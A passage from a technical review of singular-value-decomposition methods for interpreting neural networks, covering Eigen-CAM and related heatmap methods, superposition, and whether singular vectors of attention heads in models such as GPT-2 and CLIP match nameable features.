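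Similarly, in two dimensions, each entry of the average patch is the average of one channel over a window that covers nearly the whole image. These windows overlap almost completely, so all k² entries for a channel are nearly equal, and the average signal depends almost entirely on the average level of each channel. The entries are exactly equal if the filters are 3 × 3 and the digit has a blank margin of at least two pixels. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the average brightness of such an image would then determine all nine average signals, so a 1 and a 7 with the same amount of ink would have the same average signals.

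Averaging loses less information in later convolutional layers, because ReLU is applied first. If a first-layer filter responds positively to one kind of edge, ReLU keeps those responses and sets the negative ones to zero. The channel's average then measures how much of the image contains such edges, though not where they are. Channel averages can also capture how much of an image is background, which fits the groups found in the second layer of the MNIST network. Fully connected layers are unaffected because they have no patches to average.

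Praggastis and colleagues acknowledge that the average loses information about where the signal is concentrated, but they argue that strong averages can still be used to tell classes apart. Their heat maps keep this information by showing the signal of each patch separately.

### Keeping only positive signals

A vector counts as significant only if its average signal is above the threshold. Praggastis and colleagues also considered negative signals but found positive ones more informative, and they suggest studying negative signals in further work.

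The classes a singular vector is significant for depend on its sign, which is arbitrary. Suppose the average signal along v_i is +2 for cats and −2 for trucks, and the threshold is 1. The vector is then significant for cats. If the software had returned −v_i and −u_i instead, the vector would be significant for trucks. The hypergraph would change even though the network and the photographs were the same. The artificial image would change too, because the image that maximises the signal along −v_i minimises it along v_i.

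Taking absolute values makes the result independent of the sign of v_i, but it groups cats with trucks, which lie at opposite ends of the direction. Treating v_i and −v_i as two separate points in the hypergraph is better, because reversing the sign then only swaps the two points' labels, and each end keeps its own classes.

Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, avoid the problem differently. They unfold convolutional weights the same way but use the singular vectors to study connections between layers. For fully connected layers, the strength of a connection is the square of the inner product between a left singular vector of one layer and a right singular vector of the next, so flipping the sign of either vector has no effect. However, their graph leaves out ReLU, which treats a direction and its opposite differently.

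### What gets past ReLU

Praggastis and colleagues justify their emphasis on large singular values partly by claiming that only inputs strongly correlated with the right singular vectors of the largest singular values persist through ReLU, which is applied after the matrix multiplication. They credit this result to Dittmer and colleagues, whose work shows something different.

Dittmer and colleagues start from a standard property of singular values. Suppose we approximate a matrix A by a matrix L of rank at most k, meaning that L has no more than k nonzero singular values. With the counting started at zero, the k-th singular value of A is the smallest worst-case error that any such L can achieve on inputs of length at most one. They define the k-th ReLU singular value in the same way, but measure the error after ReLU:

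min over L of rank at most k, max over |x| ≤ 1, of |ReLU(A x) − ReLU(L x)|

ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so a ReLU singular value is at most as large as the ordinary one. In tests on random 4 × 4 matrices, the computed upper bounds on the ReLU singular values were often much smaller than the ordinary singular values. A layer with ReLU can thus be easier to approximate with a low-rank matrix than the same layer without it. But ReLU singular values describe the worst case over all inputs and don't come with singular vectors of their own, so we can't use them to find which directions ReLU lets through.

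Dittmer and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and on HTRU2, a dataset for identifying pulsars, and reached 98% accuracy on both. They then compared sets of correctly classified and misclassified examples, using a version of the ReLU singular values that includes the bias and covers only the given data. The largest bounds tended to be higher for the correctly classified examples. The Gaussian mean width, which measures how widely a set of points is spread along random directions, was also larger for these examples, and the difference was clearer.

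These results led to the hypothesis that misclassifications may arise partly because an input lacks correlation with singular vectors that have large singular values and are not "blocked" by ReLU. The second condition matters because ReLU can block directions even when their singular values are large.

For example, let W have rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), with no bias. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and we can choose v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2.

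| Input | Signal along its own direction | W x | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 | 3 | (−2.12, −2.12) | (0, 0) |
| v_2 = (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |

ReLU zeroes the layer's output for v_1, the input direction with the largest singular value, and keeps part of the output for the other singular vector. For the opposite input, −v_1, ReLU leaves the output, (2.12, 2.12), unchanged. No other unit input produces a larger output, so the layer's largest ReLU singular value is 3, the same as its largest ordinary singular value. We therefore can't tell from this value that ReLU erases v_1.

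More generally, if the input is v_i and there is no bias, the layer's output is

ReLU(s_i u_i) = s_i ReLU(u_i)

The fraction of the signal's length that survives ReLU depends only on u_i, not on the singular value. ReLU erases the signal completely only if u_i has no positive entries. The u_i are perpendicular, so at most one of them can have entries that are all strictly negative, and ReLU usually removes only part of the output.

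The bias can change the outcome in either direction. If we add a bias of 3 to both outputs in the example, they are positive for both inputs, so ReLU sets nothing to zero. A negative bias fits the paper's claim better. With rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and a bias of −1, the input v_1 gives (1.12, 1.12), while v_2 gives (−0.29, −1.71), which ReLU sets to zero. So large singular values can help an input get past ReLU, but that depends on the bias and the signs of u_i's entries, which the signal doesn't include.

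There is better evidence that large singular values matter for a network's overall accuracy. Dittmer and colleagues took a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 52% accuracy. They removed singular values one at a time, always taking the smallest nonzero value from the layer where this reduced accuracy least, and retrained the network frequently. Accuracy fell permanently below 50% only after they had removed 268 of the 300 singular values, leaving 18, 8 and 6 in the three layers. Because of the retraining, the remaining directions could compensate for those removed. Meller and Berkouk removed the lower singular directions from a small MNIST network with 94% accuracy and saw changes of only about 1%, which they attribute to statistical fluctuation.

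The same doesn't hold for all networks. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of three language models with the spectrum expected of a random matrix. Both the largest and the smallest singular values departed from that spectrum. In one layer of BERT, the singular vectors at both ends overlapped strongly with the main directions of variation in the activations, while those in the middle did not. Removing the small singular values could appear harmless before fine-tuning, but removing them afterwards significantly reduced performance. The version presented at NeurIPS in 2025 again reports learned structure at both ends. Multiplying each projection by its singular value ranks directions with small singular values low, even where fine-tuning has made them important.

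## How is the score computed from a classifier's activations?

We can compute singular vectors from a layer's activations instead of its weights. The best-known method of this kind, Eigen-CAM, displays the projections for one photograph as a heatmap. The heatmap often highlights the main object, but it is the same for every class. Other methods take the class into account or build the projections into the classifier.

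### Eigen-CAM

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap of the regions that support a class. The last convolutional layer has a coarse grid of positions, with one activation per channel at each position. If A_k is the grid for channel k, most methods compute

map for class c = ReLU(α_1^c A_1 + α_2^c A_2 + …)

and differ mainly in how they choose the weights α. According to Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, the original CAM uses the final layer's weights for class c, while Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of that class's score over the grid.

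*Eigen-CAM*, by Muhammad and Yeasin, takes the weights from the activations themselves:

1. Arrange the activations as a matrix O, with a row for each position and a column for each channel.
2. Factor O = U S V^T and keep the first right singular vector, v_1.
3. Compute O v_1, which projects the activation at each position onto v_1.
4. Put the projections back on the grid and scale them up to the size of the image.

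The entries of v_1 take the place of the weights α, and nothing in the calculation refers to a class. Suppose a picture has four positions and the layer has two channels, one for dogs and one for cats:

| Position | Dog channel | Cat channel | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dog's body | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The singular values are 5.66 and 3, and v_1 = (1, 0), so the map shows the dog. If each logit is the average of its channel, the logits are 2 for "dog" and 0.75 for "cat". Multiplying the final layer's weights for "cat" by ten raises the cat logit to 7.5, so the classifier predicts "cat", but the map still shows the dog.

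The second singular vector, (0, 1), gives a map of the cat. Muhammad and Yeasin show photographs in which the first two components pick out different objects. But the decomposition doesn't match components to classes, so someone has to do that by looking at the maps.

No activation is negative after ReLU, so v_1 can always be chosen without negative entries, which settles its sign. If the software returns the reversed vector, the brightest and darkest areas swap places, and multiplying the vector by -1 corrects this.

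### What the Eigen-CAM tests measured

Muhammad and Yeasin tested whether the map finds the object. They drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with a hand-drawn box, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Network | Eigen-CAM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| VGG-16 | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.3 | 57.5 |
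| DenseNet-121 | 55.1 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.3 | 48.3 |

Eigen-CAM had the lowest error on four of the five networks. The results aren't fully comparable, because the other methods' figures cover only correctly classified images and mostly come from an earlier paper. The brightness threshold for drawing the box also varied between networks.

Two of the paper's examples show how finding an object differs from explaining a decision. VGG-16 labelled one photograph "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543 and gave "collie" only 0.133. The Eigen-CAM map highlighted the collie, which Muhammad and Yeasin count as a success because the other methods failed to find it. But the map doesn't explain why the classifier answered "dogsled". In the other example, the top answer was "stole", but the map highlighted a Windsor tie, which ranked third with a probability of 0.055.

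Muhammad and Yeasin also altered images slightly to make VGG-16 change its answer. In the two examples shown, the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost the same, while the Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations maps changed. They infer that the alterations mainly affect the layers after the convolutions. The map can plausibly be used this way, but it can't explain why an answer changed if the map itself stayed the same.

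### Subtracting the mean

*Eigen-CAM* calls its directions principal components, but its formula factors the activations without first subtracting their mean. Skipping this step can completely change the first direction.

Two images from different classes might have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) before ReLU. The matrix with these rows has singular values of 14.1 and 1.41. Its first singular vector lies along the first axis, where both projections are 10. The activations differ only along the second axis, where the projections are 1 and −1. A method that keeps only the top direction therefore discards everything that distinguishes the two images.

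The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a mean of (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with singular values of 1.41 and 0, and the second axis becomes the top direction. Similarly, if the activations at different positions in a single image are not centred, the first direction can reflect activation that is present everywhere in the image.

Centring removes only what is constant across the images, so irrelevant variation can remain. Suppose each class has two images and the first number varies with the lighting, giving (15, 1) and (5, 1) for one class and (15, −1) and (5, −1) for the other. The mean is again (10, 0), but the singular values after centring are 10 for the first axis and 2 for the second. Lighting comes first because the SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, whatever the cause.

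Centring also brings back the sign problem. In the dog-and-cat picture, centring each channel over the four positions gives projections of 2.13 at both dog positions, −2.79 at the cat and −1.46 at the wall. If these signs were reversed, the cat would be the brightest spot.

### Singular patterns

*Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) factors a matrix that includes the path from the pixels to the logits. For any one image, some neurons in a ReLU network output zero, and the rest of the network is linear. Each logit z therefore equals ŵ · x + b̂, where x is the image and ŵ holds the derivatives of z with respect to the pixels. The weights ŵ and the bias b̂ are "switched" because they change when a different set of neurons is active.

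Szymanski and colleagues then divide each logit among the pixels. Their formula simplifies to

share of pixel j = z ŵ_j² / |ŵ|²

The shares add up to the logit, including the bias, but a pixel's own value affects its share only through z and ŵ. For example, a logit with weights (2, 1) and no bias is 7 for both inputs (3, 1) and (3.5, 0). The shares are 5.6 and 1.4 in both cases, so the second pixel gets 1.4 even when its value is 0.

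The shares form a matrix with a row for each pixel and a column for each class. Its left singular vectors, called singular patterns, can be displayed as images. Szymanski and colleagues rank these patterns by broad or narrow significance. Broad significance is the singular value s_i, which covers all the classes together. Narrow significance is for a single class m and equals the absolute value of s_i h_mi, where h_mi is the entry for that class in the matching right singular vector.

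Take a two-class layer with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the input (3, 1), so that the logits are 7 and 5. The patterns are about (0.87, 0.49) and (−0.49, 0.87), and they score as follows:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad significance | 6.25 | 3.36 |
| Narrow significance, second class | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| Contribution to the second logit | 3.86 | 1.14 |

Narrow significance ranks pattern 2 first for the second class, but pattern 1 contributes over three times as much to that class's logit. A pattern's contribution is s_i h_mi times the sum of its entries, and the entries of pattern 2 partly cancel. So narrow significance depends on the class, but it doesn't measure how much a pattern adds to the class's logit.

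Szymanski and colleagues examined the patterns for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, including baseballs that it had misclassified as a crayfish. They also ran a randomisation test on a small network with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The top pattern was highly correlated with the top pattern from an untrained network. They link this pattern to the mean of the matrix of shares and call it "an echo of the input image". The next two patterns had much lower correlations, almost as low as those of gradient-based maps. As in the centring example, the largest singular value corresponded to something common to all the columns, and the patterns that depended on training had smaller singular values.

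### Decom-CAM

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Decom-CAM*, bring in the class before taking the SVD. They multiply every activation by the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to it:

S = (∂y/∂A) ⊙ A

where A holds the activations, y is the class's score and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. (S here is the matrix to be factored, not the matrix of singular values.) In the dog-and-cat picture, the dog logit is an average over four positions, so its derivative is 1/4 for each dog-channel activation and zero for the cat channel. The products are 1 at each dog position and zero elsewhere. For the cat logit, the only nonzero product is 0.75, at the cat. Asking about a different class now gives a different matrix and a different map.

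The matrix S has channels as rows and positions as columns, so its left singular vectors are combinations of channels. Projecting S onto the first few of these vectors gives perpendicular heatmaps, which Yang and colleagues call orthogonal feature maps. In their examples, single maps highlight a cat's ear or the red cross on a hospital ship. A "feature" here means a component of the SVD, and the evidence that a component corresponds to an ear is that its heatmap highlights the ear in the image.

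A second stage combines the maps. For each map, Yang and colleagues keep the highlighted region sharp, blur the rest of the image and run the result through the network. The map's weight depends on how much higher the class scores on this image than on a completely blurred one. This directly measures how a region of the image affects the output, but not how the singular vector that produced the map does. Their equations also don't specify how to choose the sign of each singular vector. If each map is scaled from its lowest value to its highest, reversing the sign of the dog map makes it highlight the cat and the wall, and the second stage then tests the wrong region.

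The experiments used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One test was the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the box around the object. The others were insertion, which adds pixels to a blurred or blank image from most to least important, and deletion, which removes them in the same order. With a good map, the class's probability should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion.

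| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decom-CAM | 86.86 | 52.67 | 12.87 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 85.70 | 48.18 | 11.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.85 | 47.56 | 12.80 |

The insertion and deletion tests used 10,000 images from 100 classes, excluding any the model misclassified. Decom-CAM did best on insertion but slightly worse than both versions of Grad-CAM on deletion. Its second stage favours regions that restore the class's score in a blurred image, which is close to what the insertion test measures. The comparison doesn't include Eigen-CAM or a version of Decom-CAM without the SVD, so the gain may come from the derivatives or the blurring.

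### Principal components as a layer of the classifier

In the methods above, the SVD is applied to a finished classifier from outside. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* covers networks in which PCA is one of the layers. The layer subtracts the average activation u, computed from the training images, and projects the result onto the leading principal components:

p = V^T (q − u)

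where q is the activation of a fully connected layer. The final classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by a boundary between the training examples, and it receives only p. Anything in q perpendicular to the retained components can't affect its decision. If the SVM is linear, its score is w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … plus a constant, so w_i p_i is the exact contribution of component i.

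The paper's experiments reduced a layer of 30 activations to three components. On CIFAR-10, the original network reached 76.7% test accuracy. A linear SVM using these three components reached 73.5%, and a nonlinear SVM reached 79.4%.

PCA-Grad-CAM explains each component with two heatmaps, one of the regions that increase it and one of the regions that decrease it. It uses the derivatives of p_i instead of those of a class score. In the airplane pictures, sky lowered the first component and the airplane raised the second. A separate method, SVM-Grad-CAM, explains the decision using the derivatives of the SVM's score. For a handwritten 4, the SVM map closely resembled the negative map of the second component, which suggests that the second component mattered for that decision even though the first varies more across the data.

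The paper also ran insertion and deletion tests on the first component, measuring changes in the component's value. In the insertion test, the PCA-Grad-CAM maps beat a random order of pixels on all six datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10 (0.530 versus 0.500). In the deletion test, the maps did not differ significantly from random on CIFAR-10 or chest X-rays.

### Locating an object and explaining a decision

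Eshghi and colleagues define localisation as how well a map matches the annotated object, and faithfulness as whether the highlighted evidence matters to the model's output. A classifier may recognise a boat by the water around it. A faithful map would then highlight the water and fail a localisation test, while a map that highlighted the boat would pass.

In recent evaluations, maps that located the object well did not always score well on faithfulness. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM had the best overlap with the object, but its deletion score on bird photographs (lower is better) was about 2.6 times that of the paper's own method. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared maps for breast MRI scans. Most of the class-specific maps located the lesion in malignant cases, but their faithfulness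 scores differed substantially and depended on how the test removed parts of the image.

EigenGrad-CAM combines gradients with a projection onto a subspace. In *CAMBench-QR* (2025), it had the lowest leakage of three methods when highlighting the structure of QR codes. Leakage measures where the map falls, so a low value doesn't show which parts of the code the classifier relied on.

Changing the class is a simple way to test whether a map relates to the decision. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses a photograph of a cat and a dog and generates a map for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the classifier's least likely class. A good method should stop highlighting the animals. Eigen-CAM can't pass this test because its map is the same for the cat, dog and orchid classes. For the same reason, *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*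 (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Eigen-CAM but measures sensitivity to the class only for Grad-CAM.

*endoExplain* (2026) includes Eigen-CAM in an audit of colonoscopy classifiers and marks it as class-agnostic. The audit counts a failure when the classifier's score for a lesion is at least 0.9 but the brightest point of the map lies outside the lesion. Such a failure in a gradient-based map may be a sign that the classifier relied on something other than the lesion, but with Eigen-CAM it may only mean that something else in the image produced the strongest activations.

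## Does a singular vector stand for one feature?

A projection score belongs to a direction. To call it the importance of stripes, we need evidence that ties the direction to stripes. Such evidence can support three separate claims:

- People can name the direction, because the inputs or words closest to it have something obvious in common.
- The direction matches a feature that we already know the model represents.
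- The model uses the direction, so changing it changes the output.

None of these implies the others. For example, a direction with an obvious name may not affect the output, and the model may rely on others that nobody can name.

### Overlapping features

Singular vectors are perpendicular, but a network can store its features along directions that aren't. For example, a layer might represent stripes along (1, 0) and fur along (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. If half of the activations contain only stripes and half contain only fur, a singular value decomposition without centring gives v_1 = (0.894, 0.447) and v_2 = (0.447, −0.894). The first vector points halfway between the two features, 27 degrees from each.

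| Activation | Projection onto v_1 | Projection onto v_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes only, (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Fur only, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Both, (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 0 |

The projection onto v_1 measures the total amount of stripes and fur, and the projection onto v_2 measures the difference between them, so neither measures stripes alone. Centring the activations doesn't help if the two features occur independently and equally often, because the singular vectors stay the same. Clustering the activations can sometimes separate features that a singular vector mixes.

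Making one feature more common closely aligns a singular vector with that feature only. If stripes occur nine times as often as fur, v_1 moves to within about 3 degrees of the stripes direction. But v_2 must be perpendicular to v_1, so it is 40 degrees from the fur direction.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with ten neurons has at most ten perpendicular directions, so it can represent more than ten features only if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where one feature also registers weakly as another. ReLU and negative biases can remove some of this interference.

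Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in 2022 with a small network that compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the list. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a version with 20 features and 10 dimensions. The features settled into ten pairs, and the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. An SVD can return at most ten directions for these 20 features. Those directions also need not match the pairs, because the features are spread evenly and all ten singular values are equal, so any ten orthogonal directions are a valid set of singular vectors.

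A simpler example has three features in a plane, pointing along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If the features are equally common, the two singular values are tied, so any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane can serve as the singular vectors. No such pair can match all three features, whereas in the canary example we could choose singular vectors for the tied modes that matched the categories.

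### Nearly tied singular values

When singular values are nearly tied, software returns a definite answer, but small accidents in the data can determine it. Suppose the activations contain about 100 examples of each of the three features:

| Examples of each feature | First singular vector |
|---|---|
| 102, 100, 100 | (1, 0), the first feature |
| 100, 100, 102 | (−0.5, −0.87), the third feature |
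| 98, 100, 100 | (0, 1), none of the features |

Wedin's theorem, which Franco and colleagues use in their proofs, limits how far the first singular vector can turn when a matrix changes:

sin θ ≤ |Δ| / δ

Here θ is the angle of rotation, |Δ| is the largest singular value of the change, and δ is the gap between the first singular value of the old matrix and the second singular value of the new one. In the earlier example with singular values of 2.01 and 2, |Δ| is 0.0071 and δ is 0.01, so the maximum rotation is 45 degrees, which is exactly how far the vector turned. If the singular values had been 3 and 2, the same change could have turned the vector by at most 0.4 degrees.

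Rounding errors can change singular vectors whose singular values are nearly tied. TransformerLens' *SVDInterpreter*, a tool for extracting singular vectors from language models, comes with a warning that numerical instability can make results differ between devices. Scoring the whole subspace spanned by these vectors avoids the problem, as it does with exact ties, provided their singular values are far from the rest.

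### Attention heads in a toy model

The best evidence that singular vectors can match features comes from transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps an activation for each. Attention heads pass information between tokens. For a token with activation q, a head gives every token k a score and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. The score depends on a matrix Ω:

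q^T Ω k = s_1 (u_1 · q)(v_1 · k) + s_2 (u_2 · q)(v_2 · k) + …

Here, the left singular vectors u_i are compared with the activation q, called the query token, and the right singular vectors v_i with the activation k, called the key token. A term is large only if q lies along u_i and k along the matching v_i.

Franco and colleagues use "feature" for a direction that has a consistent meaning and a role in the model. Language models don't come with a list of such directions, so the researchers added an attention head to the toy model, where every feature is known. Each token was a sum of randomly chosen features. Training rewarded the network for reconstructing the features, and for attending to a key token when that token contained one particular feature and the query token contained another.

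With one such pair among 20 features, the trained head had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector aligned with the query feature, and the right one with the key feature. With 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 40 paired features aligned with singular vectors, and pairs that required more attention had larger singular values.

Singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another, but this didn't prevent them from matching features in these runs, because the features moved. The features that the head responded to became perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference. In a run with four pairs, the head's strongest left singular vector reached its final position around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second strongest kept moving until about step 4,000, when its feature abruptly shifted to match it.

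Alignment persisted across different numbers of features, head sizes and random seeds, but partly broke down when there were more pairs than the head had dimensions. The least important pairs then all shared the head's smallest singular vector, so the head could no longer distinguish them.

### When alignment is guaranteed

Franco and colleagues also prove results for features that stay fixed while the head learns to respond to one pair. Let x be the query feature, and let Σ be the sum of x_i x_i^T over all features that can appear in the query token. Then the trained matrix has only one nonzero singular value, and

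u_1 points along Σ^(−1) x

The same holds for v_1 and the key feature. The proof shows that training recovers the matrix that comes closest, by least squares, to responding only to this pair.

The inverse of Σ corrects for overlap. In the stripes-and-fur example, a head that responds to stripes in the query token has u_1 = (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from stripes and perpendicular to fur. The projection onto u_1 is 0.8 for stripes alone, 0 for fur alone and 0.8 for both together, so it measures stripes correctly even though u_1 doesn't point along the stripes direction. The singular vectors of the activations couldn't do this, because they depend on how the features are distributed rather than on what a head has learned to detect. But the correction can't remove every overlap when there are more features than dimensions.

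If the features are spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and u_1 points exactly along x. For a nearly equal spread, a second theorem limits the angle. Write Σ as a multiple of I + E, and let c be the largest singular value of E, so that c is zero for a perfectly even spread. If c is the same for query and key features, then

sin θ < τ / (1 − τ), where τ = 4c² + 4c

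For c = 0.05, the angle is less than about 15 degrees. Once c exceeds about 0.11, the upper limit on sin θ is greater than 1, so it no longer restricts the angle.

Franco and colleagues estimated c for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used the directions found by sparse autoencoders as a proxy for its features. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The estimates ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. Even the smallest is almost ninety times too large for the theorem to imply anything about GPT-2.

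To see what happens at such values, they stretched the toy model's features along one direction, froze them and trained only the head. The mean cosine similarity between features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the top of GPT-2's range. A similarity of 1 means identical directions, and 0.75 means an angle of 41 degrees. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random direction in ten dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.6 to the closest of ten perpendicular axes, and the vector halfway between stripes and fur has a similarity of 0.89 to both. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ, which undoes the correction for overlap, improved the match considerably, but in a real model we don't know Σ unless we already know the features.

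### Attention heads in language models

Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment in real models. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature lies along its own singular vector, then only a few terms in the sum for the attention score should be large. Because attention depends on how a token's score compares with other tokens' scores, they decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens.

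One test used Pythia-160M, a small language model with saved copies from throughout its training. The prompt was about Simon and Andrew working at a restaurant, and ended with Simon deciding to give a basketball to someone. The model correctly continued with "Andrew". Earlier research had identified twelve attention heads involved in such tasks. Over the course of training, the scores of these heads became concentrated in fewer terms, though only weakly in some heads. The concentration disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain it. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values.

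They also counted how many terms it takes to reach the full score difference. The count was typically one to four in Pythia and was also small for most of the heads tested in GPT-2, over 128 prompts. This count can make a sum look simpler than it is, because terms can cancel. The terms 5, 4, −4 and −3 add up to 2, so the first term alone is enough to reach the total, even though all four are large. The concentration measure used in the rotation test doesn't have this problem. It runs from 1/n, when only one of n terms is nonzero, to 1, when all are the same size, and gives 0.97 for these four.

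These tests show that a few singular directions account for much of the attention in these heads, but not what those directions represent. If stripes and fur always appeared together, a singular vector halfway between them could also produce a single large term. Franco and colleagues leave direct examination of features in real models to other work, citing *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), which reports independent computations along different singular directions of the same head.

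### From word lists to names

A 2022 post by Beren Millidge and Sid Black popularized naming the singular vectors of transformer weights. They compared singular vectors of GPT-2's weights with the vectors the model uses for words, and listed the closest words to each. In one attention head, the lists for different singular vectors were about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, while lists from random matrices had no such themes.

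Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions in GPT-2 medium by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its words fitted one theme. The first singular vector usually listed only very common words and, as in Brown's image classifiers, was hard to interpret. Directions in later layers were more interpretable. They also tried automatic labelling with GPT-3, which tended to output themes even for meaningless lists, so they added a second prompt to check its answers.

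Removing a singular vector changed the logits of related words more than those of unrelated words. But Millidge and Black found it surprisingly difficult to change the model's actual output, which they attributed to other layers doing similar work. So the directions were easier to name than to use for controlling the output. More recently, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes replacing sparse autoencoders with the SVD because it requires no additional training.

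### Naming the directions in CLIP

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to CLIP, using the matrix that determines what information an attention head copies from one token to another. They write activations as rows instead of columns, so their left singular vectors are input directions and their right singular vectors are output directions, the reverse of the usual convention.

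CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, so a singular vector from its image network can be compared with phrases. Gentile and colleagues write each vector as a combination, with positive weights, of a few entries from ConceptNet, a collection of more than 1.3 million words and phrases. Their algorithm adds one phrase at a time, favouring phrases that match the unexplained part of the vector and resemble the phrases already chosen. For one output direction, it chose "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". For another, it chose phrases including "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which suggest the idea of two.

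The method is called data-free because it finds the vectors without running any images through the network. However, the comparison with phrases does use some data, because it subtracts the average position of images in the shared space, computed from a large photo collection.

Two measures assess the names. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a singular vector and the version rebuilt from its phrases. Interpretability is a rating from 1 to 5 by the language model GPT-5-mini of how well the phrases fit together. The measures pull in different directions:

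| How the phrases were chosen | Fidelity | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Closest phrases to the vector | Low | High |
| Best match to the unexplained part | High | Low |
| Gentile and colleagues' combination | Close to the best match | Fairly high |

The interpretability rating partly reflects the algorithm's design, because the algorithm deliberately selects similar phrases. A consistent list can still leave out much of the vector. Even with 50 phrases, no method rebuilt every vector perfectly, and fidelity was lower in earlier layers. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the missing part may be information that doesn't correspond to human concepts. Replacing the last layer's output directions with the rebuilt versions barely reduced classification accuracy, which suggests that the phrases capture most of what that layer contributes to accuracy on those tests.

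The names also depend on whether the vector is an input or output direction. In one head specialised in colours, the first singular value links a yellowish input direction to a red output direction, and the next links orange to purple. A score from projecting an activation onto the first input direction would therefore measure yellow, although the main analysis names the output direction "red". Reversing a vector's sign, which is arbitrary, would also change its names, because the phrases used as names can only have positive weights.

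### Editing the named directions

The strongest evidence that CLIP uses the named directions comes from Waterbirds, a set of pictures that places birds on backgrounds that don't match their habitats. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each vector's phrases related to backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues then set the singular values of the related vectors to zero, out of 4,096 vectors in the last four layers, and measured classification accuracy in per cent:

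| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing the chosen directions produced a gain of almost 23 points on the worst group, while removing random directions produced a small loss. This is good evidence that the chosen directions carried background information that affected the classifications. But the edit removed many directions at once, so it supports the names as a set and doesn't show that each vector stands for one kind of background. Setting a singular value to zero also removes both ends of a direction, but the phrases describe only one end.

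Other edits had smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions whose names were related to a classification task and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random rescaling slightly reduced accuracy.

They also tried to make CLIP return safe results for unsafe searches by removing or reversing directions with names related to violence, nudity and similar content. For unsafe text queries, the correct safe image appeared in the top ten 29.5% of the time, up only from 29.3%. For unsafe image queries, the correct safe caption did so 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9%. A version of CLIP trained for safety reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The network may also have represented unsafe content elsewhere, or searching by name may have missed some of the directions involved.

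## Does a high score mean the decision depends on the feature?

A direction can represent a clear feature and have a large signal without affecting the decision, because the decision also depends on what the rest of the network does with that signal. Projection scores don't measure this. Praggastis and colleagues describe the singular vectors they pick out as "most significant for each class and hence most influential for discriminating the class", but a vector can be the most significant for a class without being the most influential for discriminating it.

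### The missing factor

Suppose the classifier computes its logits directly from the layer's output, W x. Each class has a readout, which is a vector r of weights, and its logit is r · (W x) plus a constant. The margin of cat over dog then depends on the difference between the two readouts, d = r_cat − r_dog. Writing W x as a sum over singular directions gives

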